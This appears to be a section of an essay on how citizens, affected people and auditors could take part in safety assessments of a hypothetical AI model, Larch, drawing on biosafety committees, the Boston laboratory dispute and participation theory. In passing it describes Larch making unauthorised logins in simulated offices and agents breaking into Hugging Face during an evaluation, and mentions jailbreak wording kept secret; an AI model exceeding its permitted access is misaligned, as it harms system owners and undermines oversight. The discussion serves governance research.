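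## Can outsiders take part when the evidence is secret and time is short?

The IPCC can answer every comment because it works mostly from published research and has years to finish a report. Larch's company has eight weeks, and some of its evidence would be dangerous to publish.

Suppose a company gave its full biological assessment of an AI model, Larch, to 40 citizens chosen by lottery. The document would list the laboratory steps on which Larch helped most and the wording that got past its safeguards, which is roughly what an attacker would want to know. It would also describe training methods that competitors would want to copy. If anyone put the test questions online, later models could memorise the answers. The company could instead show the panel a summary without the sensitive details, but then the panel's approval would mean very little. The company might also have replaced Larch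 by the time the organisers had recruited the panel and taught its members enough to judge the model.

Adding people increases the risk of a leak. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking the document, five specialists together have about a 5% chance of a leak. Adding the 40 citizens raises that to about 36%. Adding 40 virologists instead would raise it just as much, and they would understand the material they might leak. The risk of leaks is therefore a good reason to show dangerous material to very few people, but a weaker reason to exclude people because they lack training.

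### Which parts are dangerous?

Most of Larch's assessment would be of no use to an attacker.

| Part of the assessment | Who could see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| List of harms, definition of severe harm, thresholds | Everyone | They contain no methods |
| Result of the virus trial, 9 of 60 against 6 of 60 | Everyone | A count of successes isn't a recipe |
| Simulated conversations about delusions | Everyone, except those the company keeps for future tests | They involve no real person |
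| Real users' chats | A small panel that promises confidentiality, if the users consent | Privacy |
| Security flaws that Larch found in the simulated offices | People who run similar networks, under the same promise | Attackers could use the flaws until someone fixes them |
| Training methods | Auditors | Commercial value |
| Working jailbreaks and the laboratory steps on which Larch helped | A few specialists | They could help someone carry out an attack |

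The second row is realistic, since Hong and colleagues published the same kind of count from their own trial. But if Larch had tripled the novices' success rate, attackers would learn from the published count which model to use, so the company might reasonably delay publication until it had better safeguards.

The first row contains nearly all the value judgements. The retired bus driver doesn't need to read anything secret to help decide which harms to examine, or how bad a missed danger is compared with a needless delay. Secrecy mostly makes it harder to check the results.

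The company also has a motive to call embarrassing material dangerous. It might withhold the count of delusional replies "for security reasons" when the real reason is that the count is high. An independent reviewer would have to read what the company removed and confirm that each cut was justified.

### Outsiders on safety and ethics committees

American laboratories have included outsiders in the review of hazardous research for decades. Institutions that receive NIH money for research with recombinant DNA need a biosafety committee to review it. The rule, which University of Kansas Medical Center's *Committee Membership* quotes, requires at least five members, including at least two who have no other tie to the institution and who represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. NIH's *Externally Administered IBC FAQs* (2011) adds that these two must be local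 to the research site, even if a distant company runs the committee.

NIH is rewriting the rules, and its draft policy (NIH, 2026), open for comment until 19 October, keeps the two outsiders and specifies that they must be voting members. Committees would have to post their minutes online, with any permitted redactions. The draft also encourages them to open their meetings to the public when privacy, commercial interests and national security allow. NIH's existing guidance, *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes Template and Points to Consider* (2025), asks for minutes that show the public that a committee is doing its job.

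So institutions haven't had to exclude outsiders altogether when material is dangerous or confidential. But the rule guarantees less than it seems to. "Unaffiliated" members don't have to be laypeople, so a retired microbiologist from another university could fill one of the seats. Two outsiders' share of the votes also falls from 40% on a committee of five to 13% on a committee of 15.

Research ethics committees, which review studies on human beings, have a similar arrangement. US federal rules require at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and at least one with no tie to the institution, though one person can meet both requirements. A nonscientist must be present when the full committee meets to approve a study. These members routinely read plans for unpublished drug trials, which companies regard as confidential.

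It is harder to say what outsiders add. Charles Lidz and colleagues observed ethics committees at ten American medical centres and found that community members took a smaller part in reviewing studies than the other members did (*The Participation of Community Members on Medical Institutional Review Boards*, 2012). The community members could have been deferring to the other members, but someone who says nothing may simply agree, and someone who speaks only once may raise the only point that changes the consent form. To measure deference, researchers would have to record each member's private opinion before the discussion and compare it with the vote. PCORI's before-and-after scores came close to this, and patients' final scores tended to follow the scientists' view of technical merit.

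The committees are therefore good evidence that institutions can trust outsiders with confidential work, but not that outsiders make the reviews more accurate. A dispute in Boston provides more evidence on accuracy, because other scientists checked the assessment that residents had challenged.

### The laboratory in Boston's South End

In 2003 NIH awarded Boston University $128 million to build a laboratory for research on dangerous diseases. Part of it would study viruses such as Ebola at biosafety level 4, the strictest level. The site was next to the university's medical campus in the South End, a densely populated part of the city.

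The university's environmental report for the state included a "worst case" in which anthrax spores escaped. Anthrax can kill, but it doesn't spread from person to person. NIH concluded in a separate federal review that the risk to the community was negligible. According to NIH's *Reader's Guide* (2012), local people sued in state court in 2005 and in federal court a year later, claiming that the reviews had assessed the risks inadequately and had not considered reasonable alternative sites.

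A state judge threw out Massachusetts's approval of the report in 2006, and the university appealed. In September 2007, the state's chief justice compared the residents' campaign to a not-in-my-backyard squabble, according to Smith's *Judge's remarks irk BU biolab opponents* (2007) in the *Boston Globe*. Her court, the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, still ruled for the residents in *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007). According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Supreme Judicial Court Finds MEPA Certification Arbitrary* (2008), it did so because the report's worst case left out the damage that a release would probably do, and because the report ignored other locations even though the state had specifically asked about them.

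By then NIH had drafted a second assessment after consulting the public. It had held three meetings and set up an email address and a telephone line for suggestions. Residents wanted the assessment to cover a transport accident, an escaped insect, a mislabelled specimen, an incident involving a school, and Ebola. NIH modelled the Ebola, monkeypox, Sabia and Rift Valley fever viruses.

The state asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review this draft. The council's committee judged it "not sound and credible". National Research Council (2007) found that the draft lacked an adequate worst case and had too little information to compare the Boston site with a suburban one and a rural one. The main problem was that the chosen viruses hardly spread between people in NIH's models.

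NIH ruined the comparison by modelling germs that barely spread, which nearly guaranteed that the three sites would look alike. In an invented example, if each infected person infects 0.5 others on average, one case leads to about two infections in total (1 ÷ (1 − 0.5)), whether in a city or a village. If a more contagious germ infects 0.8 others per case in the village and 1.5 in the crowded city, the village outbreak averages five infections and dies out, but the city's can keep growing until doctors or immunity stop it.

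The public consultation may have contributed to this mistake. The committee praised NIH for listening to residents but wrote that the process had "apparently" led it to choose viruses that didn't fully address the state's questions. Nearly all the public concern was about the level 4 laboratory, which took up 13% of the building. But level 4 is for deadly, untreatable germs, which aren't necessarily the most contagious. It took the committee's specialists to point out that plague, SARS and dangerous strains of flu, which scientists often study at level 3 or below, could be a greater threat to a city.

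### What was redone?

According to NIH, its director still maintained in March 2008 that every analysis so far indicated an extremely low risk, but the agency appointed an expert panel to advise on a third attempt. The National Research Council's committee kept reviewing the work, and in 2010 it refused to endorse the sample analyses that NIH's contractors showed it. The council's 2011 report, *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health*, called a nearly complete draft "a substantial improvement".

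The final version, from July 2012, covered 13 pathogens, including plague, SARS and the 1918 flu. The contractors identified about 300 possible accidents and analysed a few representative ones in detail, such as an unreported needle injury and an earthquake that destroys the building. They estimated that such a needle injury would expose a worker to infection once every 100 to 10,000 years. For 12 of the 13 pathogens, they expected an earthquake to infect a member of the public less than once every 10 million years.

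The Federal Register's *Supplemental Record of Decision* (2013) reports that the risk to the public was generally low at all three sites, with no statistically significant difference between them. NIH reaffirmed its original decision to help pay for the laboratory in Boston.

The residents' lawsuits thus made the assessment much better without changing the decision, but that doesn't mean they failed. The National Research Council had said in 2007 that the risks might well be low at all three sites, but that NIH hadn't shown it. Even a correct conclusion is hard to rely on when it is poorly supported, because nobody can tell whether it was a lucky guess.

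The residents contributed mainly by forcing other experts to examine the disease models. They asked a good question about alternative sites, and anybody could have asked what would happen if the germ were contagious. But it took a committee of specialists to find the flaws in the models, by reading the draft closely after hearing from people who included two scientists identified by the laboratory's opponents. An independent review at the start might have found the same problems sooner and for less money. Nobody had arranged a good enough review, and the residents had a strong reason to insist on one because they would live next to the laboratory.

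They could insist because the law gave them an official approval to challenge. In most places, no public body has to approve a model like Larch before its release, so the people it might harm have no such decision to challenge. If the peer support worker thinks the company's tests are too short, he can complain, but he can't make the company redo them.

Secrecy was a smaller obstacle than the scale of the dispute would suggest. NIH released everything except its analysis of deliberate attacks, for which it published only the method and an overview. Legal caution caused more trouble in 2007, when NIH's lawyers decided that its scientists had to answer the committee's questions in writing rather than at an open meeting.

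Length was also an obstacle, since the final assessment ran to 2,717 pages. A resident reading a page every two minutes would need about 90 hours to finish it. Finishing it in 67 days, the time NIH had allowed for comments on the earlier draft, would take about 80 minutes a day. NIH published its short guide partly for this reason.

### Can a panel keep up with the releases?

The Boston assessment took far longer than any AI developer would wait. A typical mini-public is faster, but still slow by the industry's standards. The OECD collected hundreds of examples for *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020). Citizens' assemblies, the most elaborate kind, met for an average of about 19 days over 47 weeks. Smaller citizens' juries and panels met for about four days over five weeks, not counting the time needed to recruit members and prepare evidence.

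By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 roughly 14 weeks later in November, and GPT-5.2 roughly four weeks after that in December. An assembly that started work on GPT-5 would have reported on a model that OpenAI had already replaced twice.

But a jury spends only about four of those days in session. Most of the delay comes from finding people, preparing the evidence and spacing out the meetings, and an organizer could do much of this in advance by setting up a standing panel. Suppose Larch's company, or preferably a public body, recruits 60 people by lottery to serve for two years and teaches them the basics. When the company finishes its tests, 20 of the panel members could meet within a week or two and deliver an opinion well before the eight weeks are up.

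Members of a standing panel may come to see things as the company does, especially if its staff are friendly and provide all the briefings. They also become less like the public they were supposed to represent, as the leading AIDS activists did after they learned virology. Replacing a third of the panel each year and having someone outside the company choose the briefings would help, though each new group would need training.

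Some questions can be answered before the eight weeks begin. In 2002, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which treatments the health service in England should fund, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public. NICE asked it general questions, such as whether a patient's age should affect their priority for treatment, and left decisions about particular drugs to its committees. A panel could similarly decide in January how often a model may endorse delusions before the company has to delay its release. When Larch's results arrive in June, the specialists would only have to compare its rate with the panel's limit, which would hardly delay the release.

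Thresholds work only for harms that someone has thought of. None covered Larch's unauthorised logins, so those would have needed a new discussion. The panel should also revisit its answers now and then, since it might accept a 1% risk from a model that nobody depends on and think differently about one that runs hospitals.

A panel could also review Larch after its release, when there is more evidence. This is reasonable for harms that come in small numbers and that the company can stop. If Larch causes 500 psychiatric cases a year, as its assessors estimated, a panel that reports eight weeks after the release will be too late to prevent about 77 of them, but it could prevent many more. A later review works badly for an epidemic, which may continue after the company withdraws the model. It also fails if the company lets people download Larch, because they can keep their copies. The agents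 that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, so a review after release could miss that kind of harm.

### Could a lay panel rely on an auditor?

The hardest cases are in the last two rows of the table, where a panel can neither see the evidence nor wait for it to become public. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine the evidence on everyone else's behalf, much as accountants check a company's books. The auditors could interview staff and would see non-public information such as the model's internal workings, its training process and records of how the company made its decisions. A few members of the team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, and the public would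 receive a summary or a redacted version.

Audits would come with one of four "assurance levels". At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, and say that the top two aren't yet feasible.

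The levels are useful to a lay panel because a clean report is only as reassuring as the auditor's chance of finding a problem. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the company is hiding a serious flaw. A good auditor would find such a flaw 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor reports nothing wrong:

P(hidden flaw, given a clean report) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) = about 7%

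If the auditor finds only 30% of such flaws, a clean audit lowers the chance of a flaw only slightly, from the panel's initial 20% to about 15%. Nobody has measured these detection rates for AI audits, so a panel can't make this calculation for a real company. It can still ask what the auditors weren't allowed to see, and put less trust in a clean audit if the list is long.

The panel should also ask who paid the auditor. An auditor who depends on Larch's company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also call for new payment arrangements that would make auditors less dependent on the companies. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already assess models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from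 demand for audits. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and its demands on auditors are fairly strict.

Audits go out of date too. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when those no longer hold. This would be much more useful to a lay panel than a date on the cover. If an audit of Larch assumes that the model can't remember earlier conversations, and the company adds memory in July, the panel would know that the finding about delusions no longer applies.

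An auditor can also answer a panel's questions without passing on the evidence. Suppose the bus driver asks whether the company ran any other virus trials. The auditor checks the records and reports that 14 of 60 novices succeeded with Larch in an earlier trial, which the company left out because of a problem with the equipment. The panel has learned something important without seeing anything that would help someone make a virus. It may still need a virologist to say whether the equipment problem justified leaving the trial out.

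Asking that question took no expertise, but an auditor working only from the company's own policy might never have looked into it. The proposal asks auditors to consider social harms such as addiction and self-harm, and to choose their own measures when the company's are poor, but they will still miss things they have no reason to suspect. If the peer support worker reads in the redacted report that the longest test conversation lasted one afternoon, they can explain what is wrong with that without seeing any secret documents.

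## How should participation be organised?

The peer support worker could say what was wrong with the company's tests because he knew from experience how slowly a delusion develops. If the company had asked him to check its virus trial, it would have wasted his time and its own money. Organisers should therefore decide which question they need help with before choosing whom to invite.

### Analysis and deliberation

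*Understanding Risk*, a 1996 National Academies report, based its advice on a similar idea, which it called the analytic-deliberative process. Analysis means answering factual questions by methods that other specialists can repeat, such as a laboratory trial. Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh evidence, compare views and try to persuade each other, and it can be useful even if they never agree. Scientists deliberate too, for example when they review each other's papers.

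Deliberation and analysis should guide each other. In a good process, the committee says, analysts do the science correctly and study the right questions. People deliberate to choose what the analysts will study and which assumptions to use where data are missing. The analysts' results may then show that an option is impractical or that everyone has overlooked a hazard, so the group can go back and change the question.

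The official studies of the planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada covered risks to health. Some Nevadans also wanted to know how the store would affect the local economy, and many thought it unfair to put it in a state with no nuclear power plants. A more accurate estimate of cancer risk wouldn't have addressed either concern.

The committee wants organisations to involve affected people at every step by default, and to justify any exclusion. Two exceptions make this less demanding. Representatives can sometimes stand in for the people affected, and for routine decisions, everyone can agree on a procedure once and leave specialists to apply it. The second exception suits AI well because developers release new models so often.

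The evidence behind this advice is thin. According to the National Academies report, little was known systematically about which methods work, and its advice rests largely on case studies and panel members' experience. Even good deliberation may not affect decisions. California ran a long, expensive project on environmental priorities with broad participation, and the governor rejected its proposals almost immediately.

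### How much power should participants have?

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) sets out the best-known scale of participation. The ladder has eight rungs, each giving citizens more power over the outcome than the one below. On the lowest two (manipulation and therapy), officials try to win people over or "cure" them. On the next three (informing, consultation and placation), people can listen, speak and advise, but officials still make the decisions. Citizens share or hold power only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

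In Providence, Rhode Island, residents of a neighbourhood that was half black and half white discussed where to put six playgrounds for small children. Black representatives pointed out that the plan put four in the white half and two in theirs. A city official replied with a long explanation of costs per square foot. Most residents didn't understand it, and they endorsed the plan. Outside observers could see that the city could have spent the money more fairly.

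Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed lessons in how to spend money. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, so they and the planners agreed to set up new sources of credit instead. Arnstein classes this as consultation, only the fourth rung of her ladder, yet the residents corrected a factual mistake. The ladder is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. But power can still affect accuracy, since the Providence residents had found a real flaw and couldn't get a proper answer.

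*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a newer scale for AI, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. At Level 0 a company decides alone. At Level 1 a public panel advises it. At Level 2 the panel writes a rule that takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it by a process fixed in advance. Level 3 removes the veto, except where the rule proves infeasible. At Level 4 the company also promises to start a binding process whenever a certain condition arises, such as a plan to deploy a new model. At Level 5 the public system controls when and how these processes happen.

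Most experiments have stayed at the lower levels. Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for a chatbot, then used one of the resulting clauses to train a released model. Ovadya and colleagues put this at Level 1. They put Meta's Oversight Board at Level 4 for its rulings on individual posts, but note that Meta didn't design the board to represent the public. A high level therefore doesn't guarantee that the people with power represent the public.

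They see a stronger moral case for sharing power when a decision affects third parties who can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. A decision about how much risk of an epidemic is acceptable easily meets these conditions, but one about how much swearing Larch allows does not, because users can choose their own setting.

*The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes a simpler rule that gives stakeholders more power over more dangerous uses. Low-risk uses would get public comment, medium-risk uses would get citizen panels, and high-risk uses would give stakeholder groups binding authority, including vetoes. Nobody has tested the scheme, and Sahoo and Chhawacharia admit that they have no clear method for identifying legitimate community representatives. In Larch's case, the rule would also give lay people the most power over biological risk,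 which is the most dangerous part of the assessment and the part where they know least about the evidence. The kind of question is a better guide to how much power they should have than the level of danger. Lay people can have real power over how much biological risk to accept without having any over what the laboratory trial found.

### Who should do what at each stage?

The table applies the levels to each stage of an assessment. Ovadya and colleagues designed the levels for representative groups, but they also work as a rough measure of how much power a panel of affected people has.

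| Stage | Who has something to add | What they do | Their authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing harms | Groups that a harm could affect, plus a broad survey | Propose harms and say what would make them severe | The company studies each proposal unless it shows that the harm is implausible or already covered (Level 2) |
| Designing tests | People who have lived with the harm or run the systems at risk | Suggest situations, lengths and warning signs | Advice, with a published reply (Level 1) |
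| Counting results | Experienced testers can find failures, but specialists count them | Look for failures | None over the count (Level 0) |
| Estimating the risk | Anyone with a fact on which the estimate depends | Challenge the assumptions | Advice, with a published reply (Level 1) |
| Adding safeguards | Ordinary users | Show how people really use the model | Advice, with a published reply (Level 1) |
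| Setting the threshold | A mini-public, after hearing from those most at risk | Weigh the harm against the cost of delay | Its limit applies unless someone vetoes it on grounds fixed in advance (Level 2) |
| Deciding on release | The same mini-public | Checks whether the company kept to the limit | The company must explain any departure |
| Monitoring | Anyone | Reports harm | A set number of confirmed reports reopens the assessment (close to Level 4) |

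Someone needs to be able to veto the panel's threshold, because a panel might choose "no risk at all", which no model could meet. A veto could be acceptable if nobody can measure the threshold or if it conflicts with the law. It shouldn't be allowed on the grounds that the threshold would cost too much, since the panel has already weighed the cost. It would be better for a regulator to hold the veto than the company, which earns money from a release.

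Users should take part in work on safeguards because developers often misjudge how people will behave. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safety training, and developers didn't anticipate some of the ways people use these systems. Car makers have to allow for "ordinary abuse" of their vehicles, even when the contract forbids it. A few dozen regular users could probably tell Larch's company what ordinary abuse of a chatbot looks like.

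### Three ways to choose people

Organisers can choose participants by lottery, ask organisations to nominate them, or recruit people with a particular experience. Each method leaves somebody out.

A lottery gives everyone the same chance of an invitation, but people choose whether to accept. Suppose 30% of the public is worried about AI, and 6% of worried people accept compared with 3% of everyone else. If the organisers send 10,000 invitations, 180 worried people and 210 others will accept, so 46% of the volunteers will be worried. Balancing the panel by age, sex and education may not correct this. The organisers could ask about attitudes to AI on the reply form and balance the panel on that too. A lottery also treats everyone's claim as equal, but the National Academies report notes that there can be strong moral reasons to pay special attention to some groups, such as children.

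Nomination brings in people who already know the subject and can speak for many others, but it favours organised interests. If Larch harms 500 people prone to delusions and helps 600 lonely people, a charity may be able to nominate someone for those harmed, while the lonely people probably don't know that they are a group. Whoever picks the organisations also has a lot of influence. Arnstein describes officials who put a few hand-picked "worthy" poor people on a board. These members answered to no one in their community, and the usual majority could easily outvote them.

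Recruiting people for their experience is the best way to find rare knowledge, but a panel of people who have all suffered a harm can't say how common it is. Volunteers are also likely to be those who have recovered well enough to talk about it. If they all come from one support group, they may have learned to explain their illness in the same way. The company should also recruit through clinics and advertisements, and include some heavy users who came to no harm.

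In 1993, Renn and colleagues described a three-step method that gives each kind of group the role in which its bias does the least damage. Organised interests raise the issues, scientists estimate the risks, and panels of randomly chosen citizens then use the issues and estimates to deliberate on the decision. An interest group can therefore raise a concern without controlling the risk estimate or the panel's conclusion. For Larch, people with relevant experience would join the first step and check the specialists' assumptions in the second.

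Even within one stage, it is usually sensible to give a few stakeholders seats in the group and consult others. Armstrong, Gronseth and colleagues (2019), in *Participation and consultation engagement strategies have complementary roles*, studied how the American Academy of Neurology chose the questions for a medical guideline. A patient, two caregivers and a dementia advocate had seats in the group. The researchers concluded that the two methods serve different purposes.

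### Working rules

Participants should be paid, because otherwise the panel will consist of people who can afford to give up a weekend. Arnstein quotes a woman who complained that when she answered a survey, the surveyor earned $3 an hour and her washing didn't get done. Pay can also make people reluctant to annoy the AI company, so a body separate from the company should promise a flat fee in advance and pay it whatever participants say.

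Participants also need some training and an adviser of their own. Arnstein describes a neighbourhood council that approved a service centre that cost more than $2 million a year to run, then found that it referred people to the same queues at the same agencies. The members realised too late that they had no technical adviser to help them ask the right questions. Larch's mini-public should be able to choose a statistician to explain the trial, but its members should learn only what the question requires, so that they remain lay people.

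Someone from outside the company should run the meetings. The National Academies report warns that an agency responsible for a risk isn't neutral and may be tempted to steer the discussion towards the answer it prefers. Members should also have the right to add questions to the agenda, such as why Larch needs access to other machines at all. Otherwise, even with a friendly facilitator, the company would still decide what is discussed. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) cites interviews suggesting that commercial laboratories mostly ask the public for quick input on narrow questions and rarely involve it in deciding what the problem is.

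Everyone involved, including the specialists, should disclose their interests. Someone who was harmed and is suing the company may still be right about its tests, so a disclosed interest is a reason to check their claims carefully, not to exclude them.

Members should write down their views before any discussion. Suppose 11 of 20 members privately think a proposed limit is too lax, but only three say so after a day with the company's scientists. The evidence may have persuaded the other eight, or they may have given in. The organisers need the written views to identify those eight and ask why their answers changed.

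The final report should keep facts and values apart, because people need different reasons to change their minds about a fact than about a value. *Engaging Patients and Caregivers Managing Rare Diseases* cites research finding that patients and clinicians weigh risks against benefits differently, and neither group is making a mistake that more data would correct. Larch's report could state that the model endorsed delusions in 40% of the longest test conversations and, in a separate section, that 14 of 20 members would accept no more than 10%. A reader could then reject the 10% limit without disputing the 40% result.

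The company should publish a reply to every comment that, if correct, would change a conclusion, a test or a safeguard, and say what it changed or why it changed nothing. The IPCC's glacier error shows that a written reply alone isn't enough, so an outside editor should be able to send back evasive replies. Organisers should also tell people at the start what their comments can still affect, so that they don't spend time arguing about decisions that are already final, such as a fixed release date.

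### Capture, mass comments and fatigue

Organised interests have the most time and the strongest reasons to use these rules for their own ends, and in an AI assessment the best-organised interest is usually the developer. Such interests can join a process to delay it, for example by asking for one more study, or stay out and appeal to a higher authority. The National Academies report describes a negotiation over chemicals in drinking water in which the one major party that refused to take part later persuaded the US Senate to override the result.

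Cohen and Suzor argue that company-run forums need an outside check. People should be able to organise, get information from independent sources, and take challenges to a decision to someone other than the company. For Larch, this would mean funding for groups that lack it, a cap on each industry's seats, and a public body that can hear appeals. A fixed deadline, extended only for questions that could change a conclusion, would limit delay. These remedies cost money and would probably need a law. A strict deadline will also sometimes exclude a good objection that arrives late.

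AI has made it much cheaper to simulate public support. In June 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area voted 7 to 5 to reject rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its board received more than 20,000 emails against the rules, when it normally gets fewer than a handful of comments on an item. A *Los Angeles Times* investigation, republished as Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises AI help with writing such letters. A consultant took credit for the campaign but didn't answer questions about who paid for it.

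The headline goes further than the investigation's findings. Nobody has established how the campaign used AI, and the board had other reasons for caution, including a federal prosecutor's threat to sue. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency contacted about 175 of the senders. Only five replied, and three of them said they had written nothing. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of false comments could range from about 15% to 95%.

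The agency is considering whether to verify that every commenter is human. This would stop some fraud but also put off people who are busy or don't trust the agency with their details. A planner interviewed by Planning Magazine suggests asking only for a postcode, which is less intrusive but much easier to fake.

Larch's company could avoid most of the problem by sorting comments by argument and answering each argument once, instead of counting comments. If 20,000 comments take three minutes each to read, that is 1,000 hours of work, but they may contain only 60 different points. The strength of a factual objection doesn't depend on how many people send it, or on whether the peer support worker used a chatbot to tidy his sentences. When the company does need to know how many people hold a view, it should ask a random sample. Software or a tired employee may file an unusual and important comment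 under a common heading, so someone should read a random selection of the comments under each heading.

Frequent meetings can also tire honest participants. Arnstein notes that most of the elected residents in Providence were attending three to five meetings a week. Few people have recovered from a chatbot delusion and want to talk about it, so every developer may want to hear from the same ones. Describing the episode repeatedly could also distress them. Developers could share one panel, reuse its earlier answers and limit each member's hours. But then every company would share the panel's blind spots, and an answer about last year's models may no longer apply.

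### How it would work for Larch

The mini-public finishes its work before the eight weeks begin. Its members, chosen by lottery, hear from specialists who disagree about biological risk and from people who expect to benefit from models like Larch. They don't see any laboratory results. Each member privately writes down the largest increase in the yearly chance of an epidemic that they would accept, and after discussion the median is 1 in 2,000.

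The panel members also have to decide whether that limit applies to the specialists' best estimate of the risk or to the top of their range. Suppose the specialists later study the virus trial and estimate that Larch adds a chance of 1 in 3,000, but think it could be as low as 1 in 50,000 or as high as 1 in 500. Larch would pass on the best estimate but fail on the top of the range. The choice depends on how cautious people want to be, so the panel should make it before anyone knows which answer would allow the release. In this case the members choose the top of the range, so the company has to add safeguards or gather better evidence.

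For delusions, the company brings together six former sufferers (from three sources), two relatives and four clinicians. In the first week, each person separately writes down what the tests should include. The former sufferers ask for conversations spread over several weeks, and the relatives ask the company to record whether Larch encourages users to avoid their families. The clinicians make sure that the simulated users behave like people who are ill.

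Former sufferers and clinicians then judge the 60 borderline replies from the short tests, without seeing each other's answers. The clinicians count 20 as endorsing a delusion, and the former sufferers count 45. Adding the 150 clear cases gives a rate of 17% by the clinicians' count and 19.5% by the former sufferers' count. Both rates exceed the mini-public's 10% limit for delusions, so Larch fails either way and the company can publish both figures without settling the dispute. If the limit were 18%, Larch would pass on one count and fail on the other, and the company would need to investigate further.

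On unauthorised actions, the company consults people who run outside systems, including the council's technician, a school's network manager and an engineer from a hosting company. They must promise confidentiality before they receive details of security flaws. On their advice, the testers leave passwords in shared documents, as real offices do. Larch now logs in where it shouldn't in 22 of 1,000 jobs, up from four. The technician says she would notice perhaps one such login in ten, so the company has to build its own alarm and warn the systems' owners.

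These owners, unlike the other groups, can decide whether Larch may use their machines. If a council refuses, a mini-public can't vote to give permission on its behalf. The owners can also advise on which intrusions are most serious, but the company shouldn't treat any rate of trespass as approved by the public.

Each of the four people who asked for a say now has a suitable role. The virologist reviews the laboratory evidence, the peer support worker helps design the delusion tests, the technician advises on networks, and the bus driver sits on the mini-public.

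### A trial to settle the question

This arrangement seems sensible, but nobody knows whether including affected people would uncover more than adding specialists would. The National Academies committee found the same gap in the evidence in 1996. It acknowledged that many of its own examples had not been carefully evaluated and had no clear definition of success, and called for experiments.

Medical journals have already tested the effect of adding specialists to a review. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) tested adding a statistician to the usual reviewers, suggesting a checklist, and doing both. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined the statistician results with those of another trial at the same Spanish journal, covering 105 papers in all. Adding a statistician improved the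 final papers by 0.58 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.19 to 0.98. If quality follows a bell curve, the average paper with a statistician was better than about 72% of those without one. Comparing affected people with specialists is therefore a harder test than comparing them with no added reviewer.

*Impact of patient involvement on clinical practice guideline development* (Armstrong, Mullins and colleagues, 2018) also used parallel groups to study patient involvement in medical guidelines. A trial for frontier AI could combine the two approaches.

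Several developers would supply sections of their draft assessments, on subjects such as delusions, unauthorised actions and biological risk. Within each subject, a computer would randomly assign each section to extra specialists or to affected people. Both groups would have the same budget, perhaps $5,000 a section, including recruitment and training. The specialists for the sections on delusions would be psychiatrists, not engineers. Nobody would revise any section until all the comments were in, because a good comment on one section might lead to corrections in another.

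An editor would rewrite every comment in the same plain style, since a judge who reads "my son stopped eating" can guess who wrote it. The judges, some specialists and some with experience of the harm, would then decide which comments were right, checking records or rerunning tests where they could. An omission would count only if it was plausible and would change a test, an estimate or a safeguard. Objections to the company's values would go on a separate list, because the trial is about knowledge.

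The organisers could also plant a few errors in each draft to show how much the specialists and the affected people miss when they review it. They should tell the reviewers beforehand that they might do this, and correct the errors before publication. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* describes a study which found that reviewers of medical trials miss more omissions than they detect. Specialists and affected people should each design half of the planted errors, so that neither group gets an easier test.

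The trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose specialists find an average of three confirmed problems per section, with a standard deviation of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one problem, the researchers would need about 63 sections in each group, or 126 in total. The reviews alone would cost $630,000. Detecting the same difference separately for delusions, unauthorised actions and biological risk would take about 378 sections, which is probably too many for one company but not for several over a couple of years.

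If affected people found more confirmed problems than specialists, or about as many but with more that changed a conclusion, the result would support the view that participation improves assessments. If specialists found more, and also found nearly everything the affected people did, it would support the sceptics. To measure that overlap, both groups should separately review some sections, and two separate teams of specialists should review others. A group that finds fewer problems can still add more new ones, as the peer support worker did when he was paired with a psychiatrist.

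The results might also differ by subject or by type of problem. If affected people did better on delusions and worse on biological risk, developers should involve them only in evaluating delusions. If they found more omissions but fewer errors, participation would make assessments more complete without making existing estimates more accurate.

To measure acceptance separately, the researchers could show members of the public the same finished section, reviewed by both groups, and tell each person about only one group, chosen at random. People might trust the section more when told that affected people had reviewed it, even if the specialists had found most of the errors. Participation would then have made the assessment more acceptable without making it more accurate.
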